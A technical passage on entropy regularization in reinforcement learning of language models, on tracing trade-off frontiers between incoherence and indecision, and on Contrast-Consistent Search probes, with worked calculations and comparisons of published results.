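The language-model experiments mostly use problems whose answers a program can check. In the standard method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to each problem, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Entropy here means the uncertainty about the next token, averaged over the response. It is given in nats, so 0.2 is about 0.29 bits. When entropy collapses toward zero, the responses hardly differ, and the model has little left to learn from.

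*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu et al., 2025) describes tests of five fixed entropy coefficients on a 7-billion-parameter maths model. At 0.0001, entropy still fell toward zero. At 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, entropy eventually surged and the model broke down, sooner for larger coefficients. In an earlier experiment, 0.005 had worked better than 0.001. The effect also depended on the data, since at 0.001 entropy fell steadily on one set of maths problems and rose steadily on another.

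Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, attributes much of the difficulty to vocabulary size. An entropy bonus pulls every token toward the same probability, and nearly all tokens are wrong. In an artificial problem with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 were optimal, but not when one or five were.

A small calculation shows how sharp the transition can be. Suppose one token out of 100,000 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. Maximizing reward + β·H gives the right token a probability of

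1/(1 + 99,999·e^(−1/β))

| β | Probability of the right token | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.98% | 0.004 |
| 0.07 | 94% | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 18% | 9.9 |

With only two tokens, the right one would still have a probability above 99.99% at β = 0.1. With the full vocabulary, an entropy of 0.2 requires a β of about 0.063, which gives the right token a probability of 99%. If the reward then halved and β stayed the same, that probability would drop to 3%. Holding entropy at 0.2 would halve β too, which would keep the probability at 99%.

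### A floor with a stepped coefficient

He and colleagues replaced the fixed coefficient with a rule based on a number c, which starts at zero. After each training step, they add 0.005 to c if entropy is below a target and subtract 0.005 if it is above. The entropy bonus has coefficient c while entropy is at or below the target, and is switched off otherwise. Unlike in the general multiplier update, the amount added or subtracted does not depend on the size of the violation.

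A single step of 0.005 is ten times the smallest fixed coefficient that caused a surge. Steps this large can work because the bonus turns off as soon as entropy rises above the target. As printed, the rule lets c become negative while entropy is high, which would turn the bonus into a penalty when entropy first falls below the target. He and colleagues define c as non-negative, so an implementation should keep it from falling below zero.

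They tested the rule on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using competition maths and coding problems and a target entropy of 0.2. With four gradient steps per batch of responses, entropy collapsed quickly without a bonus. The rule prevented this and raised test scores, but entropy remained unstable, and they recommend the rule only for one or two gradient steps per batch. With one step, entropy did not collapse prematurely even without a bonus, and that run scored 69.2% on the AIME 2024 maths competition, close to the 70.2% of their released 7B model. The experiment shows that the rule can help when training settings cause entropy to collapse, but not that it is needed when the settings already prevent premature collapse.

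*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rule to Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a much higher floor, the model's own entropy before training. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the floor. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of a run without the bonus, so the model could improve without becoming less varied. Both teams had to choose a floor, and they chose different ones for similar tasks.

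### A band with a bounded coefficient

Shen's method, AEnt, has a lower and an upper limit. Write λ for the coefficient of the entropy bonus and η for a step size:

- below the lower limit, λ rises by η times the shortfall
- above the upper limit, λ falls by η times the excess
- between the limits, λ stays the same

AEnt also keeps λ within a fixed range so that a sudden swing in entropy cannot push it to an extreme value. It changes the entropy calculation too, by first discarding the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary.

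Shen trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on maths problems and compared AEnt with plain GRPO and with a conventional bonus at a fixed coefficient. The scores below are averages over six maths benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy band | 0.15 to 0.24 | 0.35 to 0.62 |
| Range of λ | 0.0006 to 0.009 | 0.00004 to 0.001 |
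| GRPO without a bonus | 45.0% | 61.6% |
| Fixed coefficient | 45.2% | 62.5% |
| AEnt | 46.8% | 64.4% |

The adjustable coefficient may not have caused these gains. When Shen kept AEnt's version of entropy but held the coefficient constant, the test score was about the same. Training was less stable, however. Entropy rose sharply partway through, and the responses grew longer by repeating patterns of reasoning that did not improve the score.

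AEnt also needs a good deal of tuning. The two models' bands do not overlap, so the limits for one would have been wrong for the other. Shen also set the range, starting value and step size of λ separately for each model.

### A target set from the starting entropy

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER) in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* after finding that entropy at the start of training varies widely with the model, the data and the sampling temperature. AER sets a target for each run by measuring entropy in the first step and multiplying it by a fraction τ, normally 0.4. A run that starts at 0.5 gets a target of 0.2, and one that starts at 1.0 gets 0.4. With an absolute target of 0.2, the second run would have to lose 80% of its entropy before the bonus had any effect.

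The coefficient then moves up or down in equal steps, as in He and colleagues' rule, but never below zero. AER also limits the bonus to hard questions, which by default are those where fewer than 20% of the model's responses are correct.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base and tested them on four maths benchmarks. AER averaged 51.1% and 55.4%, compared with 43.9% and 46.0% for GRPO. The best of four other methods for preserving exploration reached 50.1% and 55.0%, only slightly below AER. An experiment on the 8B model separates the effects of the method's parts and includes a tuned fixed coefficient. The averages are again calculated from the published scores.

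| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO without a bonus | 46.0% |
| Tuned fixed coefficient | 48.8% |
| Target entropy with an adaptive coefficient | 53.5% |
| Bonus concentrated on hard questions, no target | 53.7% |
| Both | 55.4% |

This is the clearest evidence for a target, which beat a tuned coefficient by 4.7 points. But directing the bonus to the right questions helped just as much without any target, and on AIME 2025 the target alone scored 21.4%, compared with 21.9% for the fixed coefficient.

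The fraction τ still needed tuning. Zhang and colleagues found the best average score at 0.4, with slightly lower scores at 0.5 and 0.6 and worse ones at 0.3 or below and above 0.8. They kept 0.4 for a different data set and for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, where AER stayed ahead of one competing method throughout and finished level with or above GRPO. A fraction therefore seems to transfer better than an absolute level, at least between maths tasks. However, they judged the values of τ by benchmark accuracy, which requires correct answers.

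### How much depends on the level

The choice of target also mattered in *STARE* (2026), whose method steers entropy by reweighting individual tokens. A target of 0.3 gave 44.2% on AIME 2024 and a target of 0.1 gave 40.4%, while the baseline, which had no target, scored 37.1%. In a separate test of how strongly to reweight the tokens, a fixed factor of 1.1 did slightly better than factors that adapted during training, so adaptation isn't always an advantage.

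*Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) recalculates its lower and upper entropy limits from each batch because fixed limits are brittle when a model trains on several tasks at once. Recalculated limits can identify questions with unusually high or low entropy, but they can't hold average entropy at a level the user has chosen because they change with the model.

Some evidence also suggests that entropy is not the cause of good performance. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with two kinds of entropy bonus for 500 steps and then without one for another 500. Both bonuses raised entropy, but neither improved the final accuracy. Their own method, which changes how reward is divided among correct responses, often improved accuracy while entropy fell. They did not test holding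 entropy at a target throughout training, so their findings do not contradict the AER results. Jin and colleagues found that the relationship between entropy and performance depends on the task. Over the course of training, the rank correlation between entropy and average score was 0.42 on AIME 2024 and −0.89 on a coding benchmark.

### Floors, ceilings and bands

All three update rules mainly prevent entropy from falling too far, because maximizing reward lowers it. Coherence training can instead raise entropy by pushing the model toward answering 50% to everything, and a floor doesn't prevent that. Minimizing incoherence selects the first of the two probe directions from earlier, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits, over the second, which has 0.72. The first direction already satisfies a floor of 0.8 bits, so the coefficient stays at zero and the answers stay close to 50%. A ceiling of 0.8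 bits excludes the first direction and selects the second.

To change a minimum on entropy into a maximum, a developer has to reverse two signs. The entropy bonus becomes a penalty, and its multiplier rises when entropy is above the limit instead of below it.

When entropy exceeds AEnt's upper limit, AEnt reduces the entropy bonus and relies on reward to bring entropy down. It never penalizes entropy, so the limit is not a ceiling in this sense. In coherence training, nothing would bring entropy down after the bonus was removed.

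When training minimizes indecision under a cap on incoherence, entropy tends to fall, so the relevant safeguard is a floor on entropy.

#### False certainty

A ceiling on average entropy does not control which answers become certain. Suppose a model's preferred option has an 80% chance of being right on each question. The table compares three ways the model could answer, all perfectly coherent and with average entropy of at most 0.73 bits. The error is the average squared difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 or 0).

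| Answers | Average entropy (bits) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every question | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Certainty on 28% of questions, 50% on the rest | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Certainty on every question | 0 | 0.20 |

Only the first set of answers reflects what the model knows, but neither coherence nor the ceiling favours it.

The penalty also strengthens whatever leaning the model already has. As the score before the sigmoid moves away from zero, entropy falls at a rate of zero bits per unit when the answer is 0.5, 0.14 bits when it is 0.6, and 0.32 bits when it is 0.8. The penalty therefore pushes harder on a moderately confident answer than on a hesitant one, whether or not the answer is right.

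Jin and colleagues observed a similar effect. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct responses higher probabilities than incorrect ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. An entropy coefficient of −0.001, which penalizes entropy as an active ceiling does, made this overconfidence worse, while coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced it. A ceiling should do less damage than a constant penalty because it stops penalizing entropy once entropy is below the limit.

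#### What a band adds

A two-sided band limits entropy from both directions. If the lower limit is h₁ and the upper limit is h₂, training minimizes

C + μ(H − h₂) + ν(h₁ − H)

where C is the incoherence and the multipliers μ and ν are at least zero. At the solution at most one of them is positive, since entropy cannot be at both limits at once. With a band from 0.3 to 0.73 bits, the upper limit rules out answering 50% to everything and the lower limit rules out certainty on every question.

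The band still allows the model to be certain on an arbitrary 28% of questions. A floor on each question's entropy would prevent that, but it would also force the model to express doubt about things it knows. Even a floor on average entropy can do this. If a model knows the answers to 90% of the questions, its average entropy should be at most 0.1 bits, so a floor of 0.3 bits would make it underconfident.

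The second limit can also apply to a different quantity, such as cross-entropy. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) studies how to sample from a finished model. It combines a floor on entropy, which keeps the samples varied, with a ceiling on cross-entropy relative to the original model, which keeps them plausible. Each constraint has its own multiplier. On a yes-or-no question, the two limits block different kinds of false certainty. Suppose the original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. A certain "no" has a cross-entropy of 1.32 bits and a certain "yes" has 0.74, so a ceiling of 1 bit rules out only the "no", and the entropy floor is needed to rule out the "yes".

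### Entropy of tokens and entropy of answers

The language-model methods control the entropy of tokens, whereas indecision concerns the entropy of answers. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) defines token entropy in a typical way, as the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position, averaged over the response and then over all responses in the batch. Answer entropy counts all responses that give the same answer as one outcome. One entropy can be high while the other is low, as these examples with ten-token responses show.

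| Behaviour | Token entropy (bits per token) | Answer entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes", in one of eight equally likely wordings | 0.3 | 0 |
| Always uses the same sentence, ending in "yes" or "no" with equal probability | 0.1 | 1 |
| Always writes the same sentence, giving a probability of 50% | 0 | 1 |

A ceiling of 0.2 bits on token entropy would accept the two undecided models and reject the only decisive one, which is always certain. A floor of 0.2 bits would do the opposite. In the third case, answer entropy has to be computed from the stated probability, because the text never varies.

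The total entropy of a response is the entropy of the answer plus the average entropy of the wording once the answer is fixed. In a long response, most of it can easily come from the wording. One bit of doubt about the answer adds only 0.001 bits per token to a response of 1,000 tokens. *PAEC* (2026) proposes controlling entropy by position for a related reason: in maths, a few decisions in a long chain of reasoning may determine which solution follows.

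For a probe, or a model that answers "yes" or "no" immediately, a developer can calculate answer entropy directly from the probabilities. If the model reasons first, the probability of the final word is misleading, because the reasoning may already have settled the answer. A model that argues for "yes" in half its responses and "no" in the other half can still give its final word a probability near 1 every time.

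The developer then has to sample several complete responses and count the answers, which tends to underestimate entropy and make the model look more decisive than it is. With 16 samples from a model evenly split between two answers, the measured entropy averages about 0.95 bits instead of 1, so the model would appear to meet a ceiling of 0.96 bits when it does not.

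## Tracing the frontier by experiment

A developer who does not know how much incoherence to tolerate can train the model at several caps and plot indecision against the cap. The curve shows how much indecision falls as the cap loosens.

### Running a sweep

The work has seven steps:

1. Fix the two measures and their units, for example the average of (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² for incoherence and the entropy of the answers in bits for indecision.
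2. Find the two ends of the frontier by making each loss as low as possible in turn.
3. Train at a series of caps between the ends.
4. Repeat every setting with several random seeds.
5. Measure both losses on held-out questions.
6. Discard dominated runs, meaning those that another run beats on one loss and at least matches on the other.
7. Plot the remaining runs together with the spread across seeds.

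Minimizing one loss alone may not be enough to find an end of the frontier. The CCS confidence loss, for instance, is zero when a probe gives a statement and its negation probabilities of (0, 0) as well as (1, 0), but only the second pair is coherent. Gong and colleagues therefore find the ends by lexicographic optimization, which minimizes one loss first and then minimizes the other without increasing the first. For a CCS probe, the coherent end usually needs no training, because it is the probe that assigns 50% to every statement.

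The effect of the random seed varies widely between data sets. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes from 30 random starting points on each of nine data sets. When the probes used activations on the answer word, accuracy barely changed between seeds on five of the data sets. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%, with a median of 86%. A developer who does only one run per cap could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the cap.

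Discarding dominated runs favours lucky measurements. If ten runs all have a true incoherence of 0.04, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.004, the lowest measurement will average about 0.034. Selecting runs on one held-out set and reporting their losses on another is safer. The discarded runs should stay on the plot in a lighter colour so readers can see how often training fails.

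### Two sweeps of the entropy example

In the stuck-negation example, where training can change only the statement's probability p, six caps trace the whole frontier.

| Cap on incoherence | p | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.971 |
| 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.881 |
| 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.722 |
| 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.469 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0 |

Any list of positive weights, however long, returns only p = 0.5 or p = 1.

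These caps are the squares of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, which makes the steps in p equal but the steps in entropy very unequal, from 0.03 bits at the top of the table to 0.47 at the bottom. Evenly spaced caps of 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 give entropies of 1, 0.85, 0.69, 0.51, 0.30 and 0 bits. These entropy steps are more even, but p jumps from 0.5 to 0.72 in the first one. Neither spacing is more correct, because, as Gong and colleagues point out, applying an increasing function to either loss leaves the capped problem unchanged as long as the cap changes with it. Squaring or taking roots only changes where the points fall along the curve.

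A practical approach is to space the first few caps evenly in whichever unit is easiest for the user to interpret, then add caps inside the widest gap.

Researchers often compare sweeps by hypervolume, which for two losses is the area of outcomes that the sweep's points dominate, up to a chosen reference point. With the reference at an incoherence of 0.25 and an entropy of 1 bit, a sweep of only the curve's two ends scores 0, the caps in the table score 0.074, and the evenly spaced caps score 0.083. The score depends on the reference point, and in this example most of the area comes from points near the confident end, so a sweep can score high without covering the part of the curve a user cares about.

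### Why evenly spaced weights bunch together

Weights also give a poor sweep on many convex frontiers. Two standard test problems, ZDT1 and ZDT2, make this easy to see. *Hypervolume Maximization* (2023) gives their frontiers, for y₁ between 0 and 1, as

ZDT1: y₂ = 1 − √y₁

ZDT2: y₂ = 1 − y₁²

ZDT1 is convex, and ZDT2 is its mirror image, which bulges away from the origin. Minimizing v·y₁ + (1 − v)·y₂ on ZDT1 gives

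√y₁ = (1 − v)/(2v)

when v is above 1/3, and y₁ = 1 otherwise. A third of the possible weights therefore lead to the same end point. The rest crowd together where the slope of the curve changes quickly and leave wide gaps where it is nearly straight, because each weight picks out a slope.

The next table compares four ways of placing six points on ZDT1 by the straight-line distance between neighbouring points. The settings are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

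| Method | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on y₁ | 0 (two weights give the same point) | 0.61 |
| Caps on y₁ | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Caps on y₂ | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Normal boundary intersection | 0.28 | 0.32 |

On ZDT2, the weighted sum reaches only the two ends of the frontier. In the experiments in *Hypervolume Maximization*, a network trained on weighted sums could find only one solution for this problem.

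Caps leave wide gaps in the traced frontier where a small change in the capped loss causes a large change in the other. De Weer and colleagues saw this when they used 20 points per method to trace the trade-off between a cantilever's volume and its flexibility. The points clustered at low volumes when they capped one goal and at high volumes when they capped the other. *ROBBO* (2025) notes that evenly spaced caps guarantee a given accuracy on both losses only if the user runs the sweep twice, capping each loss in turn.

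*Noether's Second Theorem and the Pareto Front Structure in Multi-Criteria Variational Problems* (2026) compares 20 caps with 20 weights on a control problem. The average distance from a reference frontier was 0.003 for the caps and 0.061 for the weights, and each point took 2.9 seconds with caps and 4.5 with weights. But the reference frontier consisted of the best points from the same two sweeps, so whichever method supplied most of those points was bound to score well.

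Better-chosen weights can reduce the bunching. The roboticists Botros, Wilde and colleagues look for a small set of weights whose solutions closely approximate those for any other weight, because evenly spaced weights don't guarantee a bound on the error. *SURFACE* (2026) is part of newer work that adjusts the weights to control how solutions spread along the frontier.

### Normal boundary intersection

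Das and Dennis (1998), in *Normal-Boundary Intersection*, proposed a method that spaces the points evenly by design. It works in three steps:

1. Find the two ends of the frontier and draw a straight line between them.
2. Mark evenly spaced points on the line.
3. From each mark, move at a right angle to the line, toward the origin, as far as the attainable outcomes allow.

Where the frontier is dented, the nearest attainable outcome is on the far side of the line, so the search must move away from the origin. In the stuck-negation example, multiplying incoherence by 4 makes both measures run from 0 to 1. A search from the middle of the line then reaches p = 0.87, with an unscaled incoherence of 0.138 and an entropy of 0.55 bits. Das and Dennis prove that their method does not depend on the relative scales of the losses.

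The method looks for the boundary of the attainable set, but not every boundary point is on the frontier. *Exploring polynomial models in the Search Step of Direct Multisearch* (2026) warns of false points for this reason, and de Weck and Willcox's lecture notes advise filtering out dominated points. The search can also fail if the line it follows does not cross the frontier. With the three probe directions discussed earlier, for example, the attainable set is three separate points, and most search lines miss all of them. The textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* describes a variant that uses inequalities to avoid this problem.

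The extra effort may not be worthwhile for neural networks. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Unidirectional Pareto Optimality for Multi-Task Learning with Constraints*, say that the method becomes too slow when there are many parameters. The benefit over caps can also be small. De Weer and colleagues measured a hypervolume of 0.468 for a closely related method on their cantilever, compared with 0.465 and 0.464 for the two sets of caps and 0.463 for weights.

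### The dynamic barrier method and hypernetworks

The dynamic barrier method computes a multiplier from the gradients of the two losses at every step. It needs one run per point on the frontier but no tuning of weights. Gong and colleagues used it to trace the trade-off between classification error and the sparsity of a model's internal features, on artificial data and on two text data sets with BERT. They first found the two ends of each frontier, then spaced caps on one loss evenly between them. All three frontiers were non-convex, and the method covered them evenly. Evenly spaced weights gave irregularly spaced points that covered only parts of each frontier.

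A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another network, can learn the whole frontier in one training run. In *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2021) give the hypernetwork a trade-off as input and choose a new one at random at each training step. After training, the user can enter any trade-off and get a model for it. Across tasks that included image classification and fairness, training the hypernetwork took about as long as training for a single trade-off and was 10 to 50 times faster than methods that train a separate model for each trade-off.

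Navon and colleagues tested two versions. One uses the trade-off as weights in a sum, so in theory it can learn only the convex parts of a frontier. The other is trained toward the point where the two weighted losses are equal, as Tchebycheff scalarization was in the stuck-negation example. This second version is slower because it solves a small optimization problem at every step.

Gupta and colleagues found that this second version failed on a test problem with 30 variables. Although the frontier was convex, the individual losses were not, and that was enough to cause difficulty. They were comparing it with their own method, but they used the published code.

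A hypernetwork offers little for CCS, because a probe has so few parameters that training dozens of probes separately takes little compute. It could save much more compute when a developer fine-tunes a large language model, but a simple hypernetwork grows in proportion to the number of parameters it produces. Navon and colleagues suggest having it produce only some of the model's parameters.

### Telling a dent from a failed run

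A gap in a weighted sweep may come from a dent in the frontier or from failed training. Comparing total losses is a quick check. At the weight where the results switch from one side of the gap to the other, both solutions should have the same total, as complete hedging and complete confidence do at w = 0.25 in the stuck-negation example. If two runs at the same weight have clearly different totals, training failed in the run with the higher total.

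The next step is to train with a cap inside the gap, starting some runs from the coherent side and others from the confident side, and to compare the results with the straight segment between the gap's two edges. At a cap of 0.04, the entropy on that segment is 0.84 bits. A run that reached 0.80 bits would rule out a dent across the whole gap, because its total at w = 0.25 would be 0.24, lower than the 0.25 at either edge. The weighted runs should then have found a total of 0.24 or less.

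A run above the segment is weaker evidence because both the correct answer, 0.881 bits, and the result of any poorly trained run lie above it. The case for a dent becomes convincing when runs from both sides and several seeds differ from one another by much less than the depth of the dent, which is 0.041 bits here.

Several starts may not be enough if good solutions are hard to find. If one start in ten leads to the best solution, there is a 12% chance that 20 starts will all miss it. *An effective subgradient algorithm via Mifflin's line search* (2024) compares optimizers by running them from many starting points. On one test problem, 62 of one optimizer's starts did not end on the frontier.

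#### Warm starts

Developers can save time by using a warm start, which means starting each run from the previous run's solution. This is harmless if the best solution changes gradually along the frontier, but it biases the curve if there are several local solutions.

In the stuck-negation example, suppose a developer slowly raises the weight from zero. The model stays at p = 0.5 until w reaches about 0.35, where p = 0.5 stops being a local minimum, and then it moves to p = 1. If the developer then lowers the weight, the model stays at p = 1 for every positive weight. The switch does not occur at its true value of 0.25 in either sweep.

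Caps have a similar problem. A probe that starts at the direction giving (0.6, 0.4) may stay there after the cap rises to 0.04, even though the cap now allows (0.9, 0.3), which is more decisive. Sweeping the cap both up and down with warm starts reveals the problem, because the two curves will differ. A few fresh starts at selected caps are a useful further check.

A smooth curve with no gaps can also be wrong. When Gong and colleagues traded accuracy against fairness in predicting incomes from 5,000 census records, a sweep of 20 weights produced a convex curve. The dynamic barrier method found a better, non-convex one. The weighted runs had all converged to a different and worse region, but their curve alone gave no sign of this.

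### Does the position on the curve affect accuracy?

A sweep measures coherence and confidence, but users of CCS mostly care about whether the answers are true. Fry and colleagues ran the most informative test of how the balance affects accuracy. Their midpoint-displacement loss weighs the two quantities mentioned earlier, measured before the sigmoid:

- S, the average of (θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻))², for the gap between the two versions of a question
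- M, the average of (θ·(φ⁺ + φ⁻))², for the distance of their midpoint from zero

With θ fixed at length 1, the loss is

a·M − (1 − a)·S

The hyperparameter a is a fixed weight between 0 and 1, and a high value gives priority to coherence. The original paper calls it λ, but it isn't a Lagrange multiplier. At a = 0 the loss only rewards separation, so minimizing it amounts to using principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences φ⁺ − φ⁻ vary most.

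Fry and colleagues used five data sets and four sets of activations, taken from UnifiedQA's encoder, UnifiedQA's decoder, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. To imitate CCS, they looked for the value of a whose direction was most similar to the directions CCS found. The best value of a was at least 0.9 in all 20 combinations and above 0.95 in 19. The average cosine similarity to CCS was 0.63, where 1 would mean identical directions. Separate CCS runs had a similarity of only 0.78 to one another.

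They then searched for the value of a with the highest accuracy.

| Activations | CCS | a matched to CCS | Most accurate a | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 68.6% | 69.0% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 83.1% | 82.0% | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| DeBERTa | 77.4% | 78.6% | 87.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-Neo | 55.1% | 57.6% | 59.0% | 57.4% |
| Average | 71.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 73.1% |

Four of the 20 combinations account for about 97% of the average gain of 4.5 points over CCS. The largest gain was on news classification with DeBERTa, where accuracy rose from 50.0% to 82.5%. In all four, the best a was 0 or about 0.1, so the gain came from giving coherence little or no separate weight. On film and product reviews, accuracy with UnifiedQA and DeBERTa changed by less than one point.

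No single value of a would have worked everywhere. With the UnifiedQA decoder, PCA reached 76.8% on product reviews, compared with 94.0% for CCS.

Fry and colleagues tried eleven values of a for each combination, then eleven more around the best one, and kept the value with the highest accuracy on the labelled training questions. They suggest that a few labelled examples might be enough to choose a, or that someone might find a way to set it from statistics of the unlabelled data. PCA has no weight to tune, and it beat CCS by 2.1 points on average, so nearly half of the gain did not require this search.

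#### Contrast pairs or the loss

Fry and colleagues conclude that CCS works because of the contrast pairs, and that the exact loss is not essential. The original CCS experiments by Burns and colleagues support this. PCA on the contrast-pair differences averaged 69.2% accuracy and another method based on their variance averaged 69.8%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. So once the experimenter has built the pairs and subtracted the averages, standard methods reach 97% to 98% of CCS's accuracy.

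PCA does not avoid the trade-off, however. Write x⁺ and x⁻ for θ·φ⁺ and θ·φ⁻. The quantity that PCA maximizes is

S = average of (x⁺² + x⁻²) − 2 × average of x⁺x⁻

The first part is large when the scores are far from zero, which makes the answers confident. The second part is large when x⁺ and x⁻ have opposite signs, as coherence requires. PCA thus combines both goals at one fixed balance. Substituting this into the midpoint-displacement loss, with the corresponding expression for M, gives

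2 × average of x⁺x⁻ − (1 − 2a) × average of (x⁺² + x⁻²)

At a = 0.5 the second term disappears, leaving the quantity that one of Schouten and Bloem's proposed methods minimizes. This method has an exact solution, so it does not depend on random seeds. PCA, this method and CCS can therefore be seen as settings of the same weight, at 0, 0.5 and roughly 0.98.

Their results show that the setting can matter even with good contrast pairs. They repeated the comparison using activations on the full stop after the answer. On three data sets, PCA scored 51% to 56%, while the median CCS probe scored 92% to 98% and their own method 93% to 99%. In each case, one of the next few principal components scored at least 92%, so the differences did contain a good direction. PCA missed it because another direction varied more, which shows that the loss still has to select the good direction from those the contrast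 pairs make available.

Schouten and Bloem also found a case where their method ranked the wrong feature first. In COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, the top-ranked direction seemed to track whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second-ranked direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. When directions compete, moving along the frontier can switch the probe from one feature to another and abruptly change its accuracy. The balance between the two losses hardly matters when one direction stands out, as it does with product reviews.

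In *Calibrated Contrast-Consistent Search*, a student project, Tao, McCann and Calero Forero informally tested weaker versions of the CCS confidence loss by raising it to higher and higher powers. As the loss weakened, the answers moved gradually from the extremes toward 50%. The team also tried removing the confidence loss and adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input during training. The answers were then much closer to 50%, but accuracy on film reviews was 87.4%, compared with 86.1% for standard CCS, and accuracy on a question-answering data set hardly changed.

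Higher confidence can also come with lower accuracy. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, Fry and colleagues found that CCS gave more confident outputs with UnifiedQA's encoder than with its decoder, but was 52.3% accurate with the encoder, compared with 97.8% with the decoder.

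## Choosing an operating point without labels

On the frontier, one loss can fall only if the other rises, so the user cannot pick the best point from the training losses alone. Their weighted sum does not help, because it depends on the weight the user is trying to choose.

The user can still use the losses to compare runs at the same setting. Burns and colleagues trained CCS ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which guards against failed training but does not improve the balance. To choose the balance, Wen and colleagues set ICM's α based on the speed of the search, Fry and colleagues used labels, and Zhang and colleagues set an entropy target as a fraction of the starting entropy. None of these methods provides label-free evidence that a balance leads to true answers, which would require information from outside the losses.

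### Evidence from domain adaptation

Researchers have studied selection without labels most thoroughly in domain adaptation, where a model learns from labelled data of one kind, such as photographs, and adapts to unlabelled data of another, such as sketches. Training produces many candidate models, and researchers need a rule for choosing one without labels for the new data.

Some of these rules reuse a training loss, such as entropy, as the selection score (*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, 2023). *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) compared rules on 1,000,000 saved models. In one task, models with accuracies from 40% to 70% had about the same entropy score. A model that confidently gives every item the same label also gets a good entropy score. Choosing the model with the highest accuracy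 on the labelled data worked best on average for six of the ten adaptation methods.

*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, applied 13 selection rules to more than 80,000 trained medical-imaging models, covering 11 transfers between hospitals, patient groups or types of scan. Identifying the best rule for each transfer required labels, and even that rule's choices averaged 6.4 percentage points below the best available model. They came within three points of it in two of the 11 transfers and within five points in four.

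No selection rule was reliable in every case. On one transfer, a rule's scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy among models from one adaptation method, but −0.42 among models from another. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) also found that the ranking of rules changes with the task. Selecting by entropy worked better than selecting by accuracy on the labelled data in a transfer from photographs to clip art, but worse in transfers to sketches and paintings.

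These failures are large enough to affect which methods look useful. According to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021), selecting without labels usually loses more accuracy than the best adaptation method gains over a baseline. In *SKADA-Bench* (2024), 11 methods ranked above a model with no adaptation when tuned with labels, but only 9 did under realistic tuning.

Another option is to combine the candidate models. *Addressing Parameter Choice Issues in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Aggregation* (2023) reports that four simple ways of combining models, including majority voting, each beat two established selection rules on at least five of seven data sets. Xiong and colleagues averaged the predictions of the models chosen by all their rules and reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for the best rule in each transfer. In one transfer, however, the averaged predictions were 55.1%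 accurate, while the best single model was 82.9% accurate.

Choosing a point on a frontier may be easier, because the candidates differ in only one setting. But CCS and ICM have no labelled data of any kind.

### A cap at the noise level

Scientists face a similar choice when they reconstruct something from noisy measurements, such as a sharp image from a blurred one. If they fit the data too closely, they reproduce the noise. The discrepancy principle, which *Noise level free regularisation of general linear inverse problems* (2022) credits to Phillips and Morozov, is to fit the data only as closely as the noise justifies. *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskii veto* (2010) gives the rule as choosing the strongest smoothing that satisfies

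misfit < τδ

where δ is the noise level and τ is a constant greater than 1.

For coherence, the noise is the variation in a model's answers when the wording changes but the meaning does not. The user paraphrases each statement several times and measures how much p⁺ and p⁻ vary. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on each probability, is independent between them and has no bias. Even if the underlying probabilities add up to exactly 1, the expected incoherence is

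0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02

With a cap below 0.02, training starts to fit noise. It can meet the cap by adapting to the particular wordings in the training set or by moving answers toward 50%. It might also make the model less sensitive to wording, which would be a real improvement. In that case, the user could measure the noise again and tighten the cap.

Independence is a strong assumption, since both members of a contrast pair contain the same question. Three paraphrases might give (p⁺, p⁻) values of (0.6, 0.4), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.2). Each probability has a standard deviation of 0.1, but every pair is perfectly coherent. If the correlation between the two errors is r, the expected incoherence is 0.02·(1 + r), which is zero here because r = −1. Rewording both members together and measuring the variance of p⁺ + p⁻ directly is therefore safer.

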